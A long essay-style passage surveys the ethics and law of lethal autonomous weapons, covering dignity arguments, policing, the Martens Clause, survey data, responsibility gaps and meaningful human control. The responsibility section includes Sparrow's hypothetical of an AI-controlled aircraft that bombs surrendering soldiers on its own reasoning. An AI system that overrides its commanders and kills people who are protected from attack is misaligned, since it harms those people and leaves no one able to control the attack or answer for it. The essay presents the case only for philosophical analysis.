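Opponents of a ban have a better case on misuse by armed groups, because a militia that ignores the present law will ignore a new treaty too. A ban could still reduce the number of these weapons that factories make, leaving fewer for a militia to buy or steal. The ICRC points to the large fall in mine victims since the 1997 treaty, even though some military powers never joined. But an armed group may be able to load recognition software on to a commercial drone without needing an arms factory, so a ban would probably have less effect than the mine treaty did.

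The ban would rule out some attacks on isolated trenches that might have been lawful, but compliance would be much easier to check. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on whether armies would otherwise use these weapons only against isolated trenches. It would be unwise to assume they would, given what happened to the limits on submarine warfare.

### Why police face a stricter test

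In war, soldiers may generally attack an enemy soldier because he belongs to the enemy's forces, even if he is asleep. Some lawyers think they should capture him if they safely can, and Article 36 lists this among the unresolved disputes. Police have no enemy forces to attack, and the ICRC explains that under human rights law they may use force only as a last resort, when it is absolutely necessary and proportionate. They may fire a lethal shot only if the person poses a grave and immediate threat and nothing milder would stop him.

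A target profile describes a kind of person, so it is poorly suited to judging whether shooting a particular person is necessary. Suppose a man stands in a stairwell with a kitchen knife. Sensors can register the knife, his distance from the officers and how fast he is moving. They cannot establish whether he understands the language the officers are shouting in, or whether he would put the knife down if his sister spoke to him. Some of the relevant facts don't exist until somebody acts, because he may calm down when an officer steps back. Nobody configuring a machine that morning could have determined that shooting him would be necessary.

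The ICRC concludes that using anti-personnel autonomous weapons for policing would likely be incompatible with human rights law. Troops may have to follow the rules for combat and the rules for policing on the same day, if they storm a trench in the morning and control a crowd in an occupied town in the afternoon. A weapon set to attack people with rifles would work the same way in both places, and in the town it might kill a resident carrying a rifle to guard his shop.

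A police robot never has to shoot in self-defence, since it has no life to lose. That is a good reason to send one into a stairwell, unarmed or under remote control, to keep talking to a suspect while officers stay behind a door, but it doesn't support letting the robot decide to fire. The case for letting it decide is much stronger when a gunman is shooting into a crowd and every second matters. Even then, the robot would have to tell the gunman from a plain-clothes officer who has drawn a pistol to stop him, and if the video link works, a person watching can give the order to fire.

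## Human dignity and being killed by a machine

Many opponents of autonomous weapons believe that killing people by machine violates the victims' dignity, and they would object even if the weapons never hit a civilian and recognised every surrender. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took a similar view in 2019 when he called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus replies that disgust proves little, because people often find harmless things disgusting and feel nothing about some serious wrongs. An objection based on dignity therefore needs a supporting argument.

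Philosophers generally use "dignity" to mean a high moral standing that every human being has and that limits how others may treat them. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, bases this standing partly on people's capacity to run their own lives according to their values. He admits that the idea has a poor reputation. Some writers on medical ethics call it useless, and Schopenhauer thought that moralists used the word to hide their lack of a real theory. Leveringhaus notes that people appeal to dignity to argue both for and against assisted suicide. In the debate on autonomous weapons, people use the word for at least four different arguments, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

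### Considering the life that is taken

Peter Asaro, who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, argues that a decision to kill needs a certain kind of thought behind it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may kill a human being only if somebody has considered the taking of that life and made an informed decision that it is justified.
2. A machine can compare measurements with a target profile, but it cannot consider what a life is worth.
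3. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, no person considers that life either.
4. Killing with an autonomous weapon is therefore wrong, even if the target is lawful.

Asaro argues that the person who decides whether to kill needs training, adequate information and time to think, and must answer for the result. He thinks a poorly trained recruit told to approve one target after another on a screen may be no better than an automaton. Asaro's argument therefore also counts against some weapons that are not autonomous.

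Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, considered autonomous weapons from the victim's side. A man facing a soldier can hope, even if the chance is small, that the soldier will see him as a fellow human being and hold fire. If he faces an autonomous weapon instead, he has nobody to appeal to, and Heyns concluded that the weapon's users treat him as an object.

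Both versions depend heavily on what a person must consider. If she must consider each individual who might die, very few attacks in modern war meet this requirement. If she only has to consider the attack as a whole, including the fact that people will die in it, the officer who launches an autonomous weapon might meet it too.

### Respect between enemies

Robert Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even enemies should treat each other as persons. On this view, a soldier can respect the enemy he shoots, because he targets that person for a reason that concerns him, such as the threat he poses. That relation can exist only between people. Sparrow argues that if a commander sends a machine to kill, the relation breaks down and the killing expresses contempt for the enemy's humanity.

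Kahn illustrates this feeling with an example. A university has bought a derelict building full of vermin that carry a deadly disease. Few people would mind if it sent an autonomous robot instead of workers to kill them, and many would prefer it. Most people would feel very differently about a robot that cleared a building of enemy soldiers, even if it made no more mistakes than human troops, and they may feel that the army is treating the soldiers like vermin.

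But the comparison with vermin depends less on the robot than it seems to. People have killed rats with shovels for centuries, and nobody concludes that killing an enemy by hand treats him as a rat. An army shows contempt much more clearly when it kills people unnecessarily, refuses surrender or mocks the dead. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon only because the attack is necessary, and who would gladly accept the defenders' surrender, does not seem to hold them in contempt. Sparrow could reply that an action can be insulting whatever the person doing it feels, just as a guest can insult a host without meaning to. That is true, but such insults usually depend on a shared convention, so he would need to show that people have one about machines.

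### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that killing should be done for the right reasons. Imagine two soldiers who obey the same lawful order and shoot the same number of enemy fighters. One wants to protect a town, while the other joined up because he enjoys killing. Even though the results are identical, most people would think that something is wrong with what the second soldier does. The argument builds on that judgement:

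1. A decision to kill is morally defective unless whoever makes it acts for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons, because it only produces outputs from inputs.
3. An autonomous weapon's choice of target is therefore morally defective, even if a good soldier would have chosen the same target.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat this as a defect that other considerations can outweigh, so they accept that using the weapons could be permissible if enough lives depend on it.

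Their argument faces a difficulty over who makes the decision. If a machine cannot act for reasons, it is doubtful that it decides anything in the morally relevant sense. It may just be a complicated tool, like a fuse, in which case the reasons that count are those of the officer who launched it, and she may have excellent ones. If she sent the weapon to stop the defenders of a trench from shelling a town, that is a reason for each strike on an armed defender. A supporter of the argument can answer that she had no reason to kill this defender rather than the one beside him, but a soldier who fires into a charging line often has no such reason either.

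### The freedom to spare someone

In *Programmed to Obey*, the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make a newer argument, which they say holds even if machines obey the law better than soldiers do. They point out that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, so a soldier can choose to hold back. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war. They argue that autonomous weapons would systematically use all the force the law authorises, with no person there to choose restraint.

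While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because the trousers made it hard to see him as anything but a fellow human being. An autonomous weapon that matched the man to its target profile would have attacked him.

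Asaro and Heyns are concerned with the dignity of the person who dies. Shany and Shereshevsky treat agency as a part of dignity, so in their view delegation also takes dignity from the people on the attacking side, who lose the chance to choose mercy. Leveringhaus makes the related point that people can no longer revise their decision to kill once a machine delivers the force, though he doesn't think this makes the weapons repugnant.

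Engineers could program mercy into a weapon by having it spare anyone who is undressed or carrying a wounded comrade, or ignore one lawful target in ten. That would save lives, and the people spared would have little reason to object. But the people who wrote the rule would have chosen mercy for a category in advance, whereas Orwell responded to a particular man holding up his trousers, a detail no one writing such a rule would have anticipated.

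A more awkward objection is that soldiers may be unfair in choosing whom to spare. A soldier could lawfully spare the enemies who look like his brothers and shoot the rest. Many soldiers also have less freedom than Shany and Shereshevsky suggest, since an officer may punish a man who refuses to fire. The argument about what war would lose if nobody could hold back is still persuasive, but it would help to know how often soldiers do hold back.

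### Artillery, landmines and unseen victims

If an argument from dignity rules out autonomous weapons, it may also rule out long-established kinds of attack in which soldiers kill people they never see. A gun crew shells a trench ten kilometres away because an observer has reported troops there. A pilot bombs a barracks at night without knowing who is asleep inside. A soldier buries an anti-personnel mine, and someone steps on it a year later.

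| Argument | Artillery on a trench | Bomb on a barracks | Anti-personnel mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone must consider each life taken | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Someone must consider each attack | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Enemies must stand in a relation of respect | Acceptable if aiming at people in a known place is enough | Same as artillery | Wrong |
| Killing needs the right reasons | Acceptable if the crew's reasons are good | Acceptable if the pilot's reasons are good | Unclear, because the soldier had reasons but did not choose the victim |
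| Someone must be free to spare the target | Partly acceptable: the crew can hold fire but cannot see whom they would spare | Same as artillery | Wrong |

Most people who make these arguments would gladly give up anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines are a harder case for them, because these mines are still lawful and also kill people whom nobody has considered or had a chance to spare.

According to Dean's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* (2022), the standard reply to the dignity objection is that autonomous weapons should be no less acceptable than artillery and cruise missiles. Dean credits this reply to Jenkins and Purves, two of the three philosophers who made the argument about right reasons. Few people who worry about dignity want to ban artillery, so they have to explain how autonomous weapons differ from it.

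One difference is that the gun crew's officer decides to attack a particular place at a particular time, based on what she knows about it now, while an officer who launches an autonomous weapon decides to attack whatever later matches the target profile. This difference is real, but it is a matter of degree. A drone that may search one trench for five minutes after an observer has seen soldiers there is quite close to an artillery barrage. Guns that fire at a crossroads at intervals all night, in case someone is there, are closer to a minefield. If the distance between the decision and the death is what matters, dignity supports tight limits on where and for how long a weapon may search, but not a ban on every weapon that selects people as targets.

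A drone also differs from a shell in that it selects individuals. If it kills one man in a group of ten, it has selected him by comparing measurements with a profile. Defenders of the dignity argument can say that such a choice ought to rest on a judgement about him. But if a shell had killed him, its path and the wind would have determined who died, and it is hard to see why a crude comparison is more degrading than chance. It would be more degrading if the profile itself were insulting. For example, a weapon that attacked men with a certain skin colour would wrong them in a way that a stray splinter would not.

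### Doubts about relying on dignity

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks that people use the word "dignity" too freely in this debate. He would reserve it for grave wrongs to particular people, and doubts that a victim's dignity depends on whether the weapon that kills him has a crew. Amanda Sharkey, a British robotics researcher, accepts that autonomous weapons violate dignity in some senses of the word, but points out that other weapons and technologies do too. Because the word also has several meanings, she advises opponents of autonomous weapons to combine the dignity objection with others about the law and the risk of war.

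Leveringhaus asks whether the objection applies to soldiers. Programming an autonomous weapon to kill civilians violates their dignity, but so does bombing them, so the weapon is not the source of the wrong. Enemy soldiers have no claim against attack during combat, and armies treat soldiers as instruments to a degree that would be wrong with civilians. Leveringhaus therefore thinks opponents of autonomous weapons have to show why these weapons go too far when a rifle doesn't. He calls the question hard to answer conclusively.

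A simpler objection is that most people would rather face the attacker who makes fewer mistakes. A mechanic who works beside a military radar would want the enemy to send an accurate drone rather than a frightened patrol if the drone were less likely to kill her, and it would be odd to tell her that the patrol is better for her dignity.

Defenders of the dignity argument reply that dignity is not measured by outcomes, and that a person can prefer something that still wrongs her. A worker may put up with a boss's insults because she needs the job, but the insults still wrong her. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that the drone might wrong the mechanic. Her preference shows that she cares more about surviving, and an army that ignored it in the name of her dignity would not be taking her judgement seriously enough. The reply works better for soldiers. If the drone is targeting a soldier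 and its accuracy makes his death more certain, he has no reason to prefer it, and may well prefer a human enemy who might take pity on him.

### When dignity may favour the machine

Kahn turns the argument around and claims that respect for dignity can sometimes require autonomous weapons. He uses three imaginary cases, all set in a just war in which an officer has to capture an important position:

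- In the first case the only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while a very advanced autonomous weapon could tell civilians from fighters with high accuracy. Kahn thinks that the officer may use the weapon.
- In the second case, capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of a group of civilians. He thinks that she must use it.
- In the third case she has a well-behaved company as well, but the weapon is still better at sparing civilians. He thinks that she must use the weapon here too, unless something else counts against it.

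Kahn grants for the sake of argument that the weapon expresses contempt for the enemy soldiers. But he distinguishes basic dignity from other kinds. Torture, rape and enslavement violate basic dignity because they badly damage a person's ability to direct her own life. In his view, failing to protect civilians as well as possible probably violates basic dignity too, while expressing contempt for soldiers does not. He gives basic dignity nearly absolute priority over the other kinds.

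The first case is persuasive, since nobody would want to send soldiers who will massacre villagers. The third is less persuasive because it gives civilians such strong priority. If contempt really wrongs the enemy soldiers, it seems too quick to say that any improvement for civilians, however small, outweighs that wrong. An army that could lower expected civilian deaths from 1 to 0.99 by using the weapon would have to use it against a thousand soldiers, whatever that did to their dignity.

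The priority rule also cannot justify using the weapon where there are no civilians. In the isolated mountain trench, the officer cannot say that she is using it to protect villagers. She could cite her own soldiers' lives, but Kahn's argument does not cover that reason. He accepts that if the contempt is real, using the weapon will be wrong in many situations, and the trench may well be one of them. This is awkward for armies, which might otherwise think that a weapon that targets people is easiest to justify in an isolated trench.

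Kahn's cases involve machines that did not exist when he wrote. He said in 2022 that there were few, if any, settings where an autonomous weapon would consistently do better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers. His disagreement with Asaro still affects what governments should do now. They should stop developing the weapons if Asaro is right, but if Kahn is right, dignity is a reason to continue and should guide what engineers try to build.

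### People inside the target

Arguments from dignity fit the ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects less well than they seem to. A tank has a crew, and a warship may have hundreds of people on board. If it is wrong to kill someone without considering the life being taken, a drone that recognises only the tank seems no better than one that recognises soldiers. Its sensors do not detect that anyone is inside, and the crew have nobody to appeal to.

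One way to defend the line is by what the attacker aims to do. Leveringhaus describes a Kantian view of why killing civilians deliberately is worse than killing them as a side effect. Someone who bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender uses their deaths for his purpose. If he instead bombs a munitions factory, foreseeing that people nearby will die, he doesn't use their deaths, because his plan would work just as well if they all survived. The same test can apply to attacks on soldiers. An attacker who only needs to destroy a tank would succeed even if the crew jumped out in time, whereas a weapon that targets individual soldiers succeeds only by hitting them.

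This gives some support to stricter treatment of weapons that target people. But many commanders who attack a tank also want its crew dead, because trained crews can be harder to replace than tanks. Leveringhaus himself thinks that, with autonomous weapons, harm as a side effect is the more troubling kind.

An officer can also consider the people inside a target before launch. If she knows that each radar in the valley usually has three operators, she can ask whether destroying one is worth three lives. An artillery officer gives about as much thought to the soldiers in a trench. This judgment would satisfy the looser version of Asaro's first premise but not the strict one. Someone who holds the strict version should also want to ban autonomous attacks on crewed vehicles. Autonomous weapons could then attack only targets with nobody inside, such as incoming missiles and empty drones, much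 like the targets of a ship's close-in gun.

### The Martens Clause

An action that violates dignity might be unlawful under the Martens Clause even if no treaty mentions it. The clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. When governments there could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army, Martens proposed a declaration that people would remain protected even in cases the treaty did not cover. In its modern form, the clause places civilians and combatants under principles that come from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". It appears in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions and, in similar words, in the preamble to the CCW.

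Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens clause. On a narrow reading, it only restates that customary law still applies when a treaty has a gap. On a broader reading, humanity and public conscience guide the interpretation of unclear rules. On the broadest reading, a weapon can be illegal simply because it conflicts with them. Campaigners who say that autonomous weapons already violate the clause need something close to the broadest reading, which many governments reject. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. Yet it did not conclude from the clause that using nuclear weapons would be illegal in every circumstance, which suggests that autonomous weapons would be hard to ban on this basis alone.

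Shany and Shereshevsky look for a legal basis for human control and find some support in the general principles of humanitarian law and more in human rights law. In combat, humanitarian law usually takes priority because it is more specialised. But they argue that human rights law might take priority on this question, because the people who wrote humanitarian law did not foresee machines that select their own targets.

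The clause does not say how to find out what the public conscience demands. Governments' statements, UN resolutions, the views of religious leaders and opinion polls could all count as evidence.

### What the public thinks

Early polls found majorities against autonomous weapons. In a 2013 survey that Dean describes, 39 per cent of respondents strongly opposed them and another 16 per cent somewhat opposed them. In a survey that Human Rights Watch published in 2021, the figures were about 42 and 19 per cent. Two-thirds of the opponents in the later survey said the weapons would cross a moral line, so about 40 per cent of all respondents gave that reason.

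Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report a larger and more detailed study in *Beyond Killer Robots*. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online between January and March 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

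The average answers in eight of the countries were:

| Country | Autonomous system that destroys enemy units is appropriate | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 6.09 |
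| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in all nine countries. Support for lethal uses fell as people had less of a role in the decision, and fell most when they had none. But Britain was the only country where average support for the autonomous system was below 4, the middle of the scale, and even there answers varied widely.

The two columns are hard to reconcile, because someone who firmly believes that machines should never decide on life and death without human control should find the autonomous system quite inappropriate. The wording probably explains part of the gap. The "defence" system destroys "enemy units", which can sound like missiles or tanks, while the other statement mentions life and death. People also tend to agree with general statements in surveys. Some respondents had no opinion on the system. In Britain, 767 of the 1,000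 rated it, while 934 answered the question about life and death.

Jungherr and colleagues found that principled opposition to lethal autonomy hardly predicted people's overall view of military AI. It did predict lower support for the autonomous system, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support about four times as strongly. The researchers did not survey people in Ukraine, Russia or Israel, who might answer differently after years of war. They also did not ask respondents to choose between a human attacker and a machine that kills fewer civilians, so we cannot tell how many would keep their objection if it meant more civilian deaths.

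These results matter for another of Sparrow's arguments, which holds that what counts as respectful depends partly on convention. Societies disagree about what counts as mutilating a corpse, for instance, but a soldier who does what his own society regards as mutilation still shows disrespect. According to Sparrow, there is widespread revulsion at the idea of sending robots to kill, so sending them is disrespectful in the same way. He accepts that this could change if people became used to the weapons.

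An average near the middle of the scale is weak evidence of widespread revulsion, though the near-universal support for human control is some evidence of a convention. Dean accepts the revulsion for the sake of argument and asks how much it should count. Jenkins and Purves think a convention deserves respect only if sound moral reasons support it. Dean tests this view with two imaginary requests from a nation at war. In the first, the nation asks its enemy to send only soldiers of northern European descent, because it considers no one else a worthy opponent. The enemy can ignore that request. In the second, the nation asks the enemy to use ammunition without copper, because it believes copper contaminates the soul. Even if the belief is superstition, the enemy has some reason to comply if other ammunition works equally well.

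Dean concludes that public revulsion gives armies some reason to avoid autonomous weapons, but that saving lives can easily outweigh that reason. If copper ammunition would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, the enemy should use it. Similarly, in a society where touching strangers with the left hand is an insult, a rescuer should still use both hands to pull a woman out of a burning car.

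Opinion polls can therefore show what people regard as disrespectful, and they may help lawyers judge what the public conscience demands. They cannot show that killing by machine is wrong in itself, since majorities have approved of terrible things and condemned harmless ones. That people find such killing degrading is a weak reason against it, but it can be enough when there is little reason to use an autonomous weapon. If a remotely piloted drone could do the same job with no more danger to anyone, the army would have no good answer to people who find the autonomous one degrading.

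## Responsibility and meaningful human control

Asaro's argument about dignity requires whoever decides to kill someone to answer for the result. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that once a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It bombed them for something like reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or because the attack would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the machine does it.

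### Why Sparrow thinks nobody is to blame

The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the system might sometimes attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk by using it. The more a machine learns from its own experience, the less its behaviour follows from what the programmers wrote. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for what such a machine does to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

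Armies would probably prefer to blame the officer who sent the aircraft, as they might blame an officer who ordered artillery fire if a shell went astray. Sparrow thinks this is fair for weapons that are only tools. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders no longer determine whom it kills, and he thinks it is unfair to blame her for a choice she did not make and could not control.

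The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that we can treat something as responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer. An army could scrap the aircraft or rewrite its software, but neither would punish a machine that cannot suffer.

Sparrow's closest human parallel is the child soldier. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that his officers cannot fully control, but he is too young to bear full blame for them. Similarly, Sparrow's aircraft acts too independently for anyone else to be responsible for what it does, and it lacks the capacities it would need to be held responsible itself.

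Sparrow argues that using such a weapon is wrong because an army fights justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks we owe this even to our enemies, because if nobody has to answer for their deaths, we treat those deaths as if they did not matter.

This condition is too strong if it applies to every death. A shell with an undetectable flaw may fall short and kill a family without anyone being to blame, and few people would give up artillery for that reason. But Sparrow can reply that such accidents are rare, whereas nobody would be responsible for the attacks of the aircraft in his example even when it worked normally. His argument then depends on how often there would in fact be nobody to blame.

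### Answering for the risk

Miller thinks we would not so easily run out of people to blame. He holds leaders responsible for the harm done by weapons they should have known were unpredictable, and he thinks designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. The weapon's choice of target does not excuse them, just as someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground is responsible for the child it bites.

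This is a good answer to what Sparrow says about the commander. She could not foresee what the machine would attack, but she knew that she could not foresee it, and that was a reason not to launch. How far the answer reaches depends on what people knew beforehand. Suppose a weapon that hunts troop carriers destroys a civilian bus:

| Before the launch | Who is to blame for the bus |
|---|---|
| The commander knew that the weapon confused buses with troop carriers | The commander |
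| The manufacturer hid the trials in which it attacked buses | The manufacturer |
| Officials skipped the trials and told the commander that the weapon was safe | The officials |
| Everyone tested it carefully and accepted a small, known risk to buses | Nobody for this mistake, though the people who accepted the risk must justify it |
| Nobody could have known about the fault | Nobody |

Medical regulators may approve a vaccine even though they know it will kill one patient in several million. They owe a victim's family an explanation and probably compensation, but they did nothing wrong if the vaccine was worth that small risk. The excuse that nobody could have known about a fault gets weaker as people learn more about this kind of software. If an army knows that machine-learning software can fail in ways nobody has identified, it cannot claim to be completely surprised when that happens.

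The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where the weapon can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible, and that she is responsible for the damage if she uses it anywhere else. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines the control she needs. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without the order. The officer in the valley has this kind of control over the destruction of a radar if her loitering munition would find and hit one in any similar valley.

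Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, find a weakness in both proposals. The officer must be confident that the real valley resembles the one she has in mind, and the longer and busier the mission, the less confident she can be. The enemy may drive a mobile radar from an empty field to a spot beside a school. If she had good reason to think this would not happen, she can say, perhaps correctly, that she did not know.

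In court, that defence could succeed even when she is morally to blame. Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, point out that a war crime requires intent or knowledge. The commander can say she did not expect the software to make such a bizarre error. The engineers can say they could not test it on every battlefield, and the officials who reviewed the weapon can say it was too complex to assess fully. A court might then convict nobody of an act that would have been a war crime if a soldier had done it.

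Some lawyers suggest that the state should pay for all civilian damage, whoever was at fault. This would help the victims, and states could introduce it before the philosophical debate is settled. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation cannot replace a trial, because a court that convicts someone also declares that the act was wrong and punishes the individual who did it. But this legal gap exists partly because of how legislators have written the law. They could make it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon recklessly, and the commander's ignorance would then be part of the case against her.

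### What commanders already answer for

Commanders also answer for much that they neither did nor saw. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her crew negligently hits another ship. The navy removes her from command anyway, because her job was to build a crew that could sail safely without her. Filler argues that a commander who authorises an autonomous weapon against certain types of target, within set limits, has likewise delegated only the execution. If no one has to answer for the result, he blames the institution, which either chose that arrangement or let it develop.

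The example shows that responsibility can be fixed in advance, and that people accept it when they take the job. But losing a command is a much lighter consequence than a conviction for murder. It may be fair to remove a captain for something she could hardly have prevented, but it is clearly unfair to imprison her for it. The crew members who steered the ship can also answer for the collision themselves. If a machine had been steering, any blame that would have gone to a careless helmsman would have to go to someone else or to nobody, because a machine cannot answer for what it does.

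Miller argues that when people act together for a shared purpose and each does part of a killing, each is morally responsible for the death jointly with the others. In his example, a soldier reports a man digging beside a road, analysts study drone video and conclude that the man is burying a bomb, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller adds that institutions can create new responsibilities. For example, an army could appoint an officer who must certify that a weapon is fit for a particular region. If she signs without reading the trial results and the weapon then attacks farm vehicles, the failure will clearly be hers.

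Careful job descriptions can therefore close the gaps caused by confusion about who was supposed to check what, but they cannot give anyone knowledge that nobody has. Naming someone as responsible also achieves little if that person could not have acted differently, and it can make it easy to find a scapegoat. Filler warns that senior leaders may claim they knew too little about the system, so that the blame falls on an operator who had no practical chance to intervene.

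### Accepting responsibility as a gamble

In 2022 Taddeo and Blanchard proposed that people could close the responsibility gap by accepting responsibility before anything goes wrong. They focus on moral responsibility that others attribute fairly and that the person accepts as a judgement on her character. When an unpredictable weapon does something its user neither intended nor foresaw, the usual grounds for such a judgement may be missing. She can still take what they call a moral gambit by using the weapon in the hope that it will behave as expected and agreeing beforehand to treat any unexpected harm as her own doing.

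People make commitments like this in ordinary life. Someone who borrows a friend's car may promise to pay for any damage, even if it is not his fault, and his friend is then entitled to the money. The promise also gives him a reason to drive carefully. Similarly, an officer who knows she will have to answer for whatever the weapon does may ask harder questions about its trials.

Taddeo and Blanchard accept this gamble only for autonomous weapons that do not use lethal force. That limit seems right, because the driver can pay for a dented door but the officer cannot make up for a death. She risks her reputation and perhaps her career on a bet that could kill the family on the farm, who never agreed to it. Her promise to take the blame also does not make the weapon less likely to hit the farm. If she can reduce that risk, doing so matters more than the promise.

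### From a slogan to a list of elements

The demand for meaningful human control concerns both a weapon's effects and who answers for them. It is a reply to Sparrow because it is meant to ensure that the conditions for fair blame are met before the weapon is used. An officer who understood the weapon, knew the place and could have prevented the strike has no good reason to say that the machine did it and not her.

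According to Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" when he called on the British government in 2013 to regulate autonomous weapons. Moyes wanted human control over "individual attacks", but he and his organisation said little at first about what would make control meaningful. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the vagueness helped because diplomats with no technical training could understand the phrase and governments that disagreed could all support it. They could also discuss what people must do without first settling what counts as an autonomous machine.

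*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper that Heather Roff wrote with Moyes for the 2016 Geneva talks, explains the phrase in more detail, starting from two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that she should, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control, so putting someone in the loop is not enough.

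Roff and Moyes then list what strengthens control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and open to inspection by its users
- accurate information about the aim, the technology and the place of use
- a person who acts while that information is still current, with some possibility of stepping in later
- accountability, so that people know beforehand that they will face consequences

Some proponents of meaningful human control want a person to exercise legal judgement over each attack at the tactical level, where a commander knows the particular place and target. A general who approves a month-long campaign is too far removed from each attack to make that judgement. They also want to prohibit a weapon from moving from one attack to another unless a person orders it to.

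Much then depends on what counts as "an attack". Roff and Moyes accept that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, and that the law sets no exact limit of distance or time. Three drones that hit three radars in one valley within ninety minutes are probably part of a single attack. But an army could also call a swarm's week-long search of a whole province one attack, and then a single launch order would satisfy the rule. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to stop armies from defining the term so broadly that the law no longer demands any particular judgement.

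Roff and Moyes also hope to avoid a new theory of blame. Existing law holds commanders responsible for crimes by subordinates under their effective control. If armies treat autonomous weapons as tools, and someone has real control over each attack, courts can mostly ask what that person ordered and knew. Roff and Moyes admit that the law may need to change, since some writers think a commander could at most be guilty of recklessness and say international law had no framework for prosecuting recklessness in combat. For the near future, Roff suggests comparing advanced weapons with the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. A handler who trains or looks after the animal badly has neglected a duty, whatever the animal intended.

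### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained that engineers and officials still had no detailed theory of meaningful human control. They built one from an account of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these ideas into two conditions for a system that includes machines:

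- *Tracking:* the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- *Tracing:* its behaviour can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person to press a button, and someone who presses one can still fail both. For example, a conscript might approve targets he does not understand, using a system that would have behaved the same way whatever the people in front of it were doing.

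One way to test tracking is to change a relevant fact and see whether the system's behaviour changes with it. For example, a ship's crew switch off its defence gun when they enter a harbour, and at sea they can hold fire if one of their own helicopters approaches. The gun cannot recognise a harbour, but the gun and crew together respond to most of the reasons that matter. If the crew stopped paying attention, or could not reach the switch in time, the system would respond to fewer of them.

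The gun can also pass the tracing test if the captain has trained with it, has seen what it fires at by mistake, and knows that an inquiry will question her if it shoots down an airliner. The same gun fails the test if she took over the ship yesterday and has only a salesman's word that it is safe.

A drone that searches a city for military trucks for a whole day, with no link to its users, fails tracking by a wide margin. During that day, a market might open on one of the streets, a driver might abandon his truck and surrender, and an ambulance might stop beside the empty truck. Each of these events is a reason to hold fire, but the drone would attack anyway unless its designers had prepared it for them, and nobody outside the drone could intervene.

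It is less clear whether the drone meets the tracing condition. The commander may know its error rates and expect to answer for what it does. But tracing also requires her to understand its possible effects, and nobody can foresee a day in a city well enough for that. If she knows this and launches the drone anyway, she is to blame, but blaming her does not protect the people in the market. Conversely, a drone's software might reliably spare civilians even though the soldiers who use it have no idea how it works or where it fails. That drone might track the relevant reasons quite well, but nobody would be in a position to answer for it.

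Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that autonomous weapons were likely to fail tracking, the requirement that a system respond to the relevant human reasons. Wood objects that this requirement is too demanding. His office thermostat keeps the room at 72 degrees Fahrenheit and does not respond when a colleague with a medical condition needs it warmer. Wood still controls the thermostat, and he is at fault if he forgets to change the setting. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle and uses that control criminally. Wood adds that no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons.

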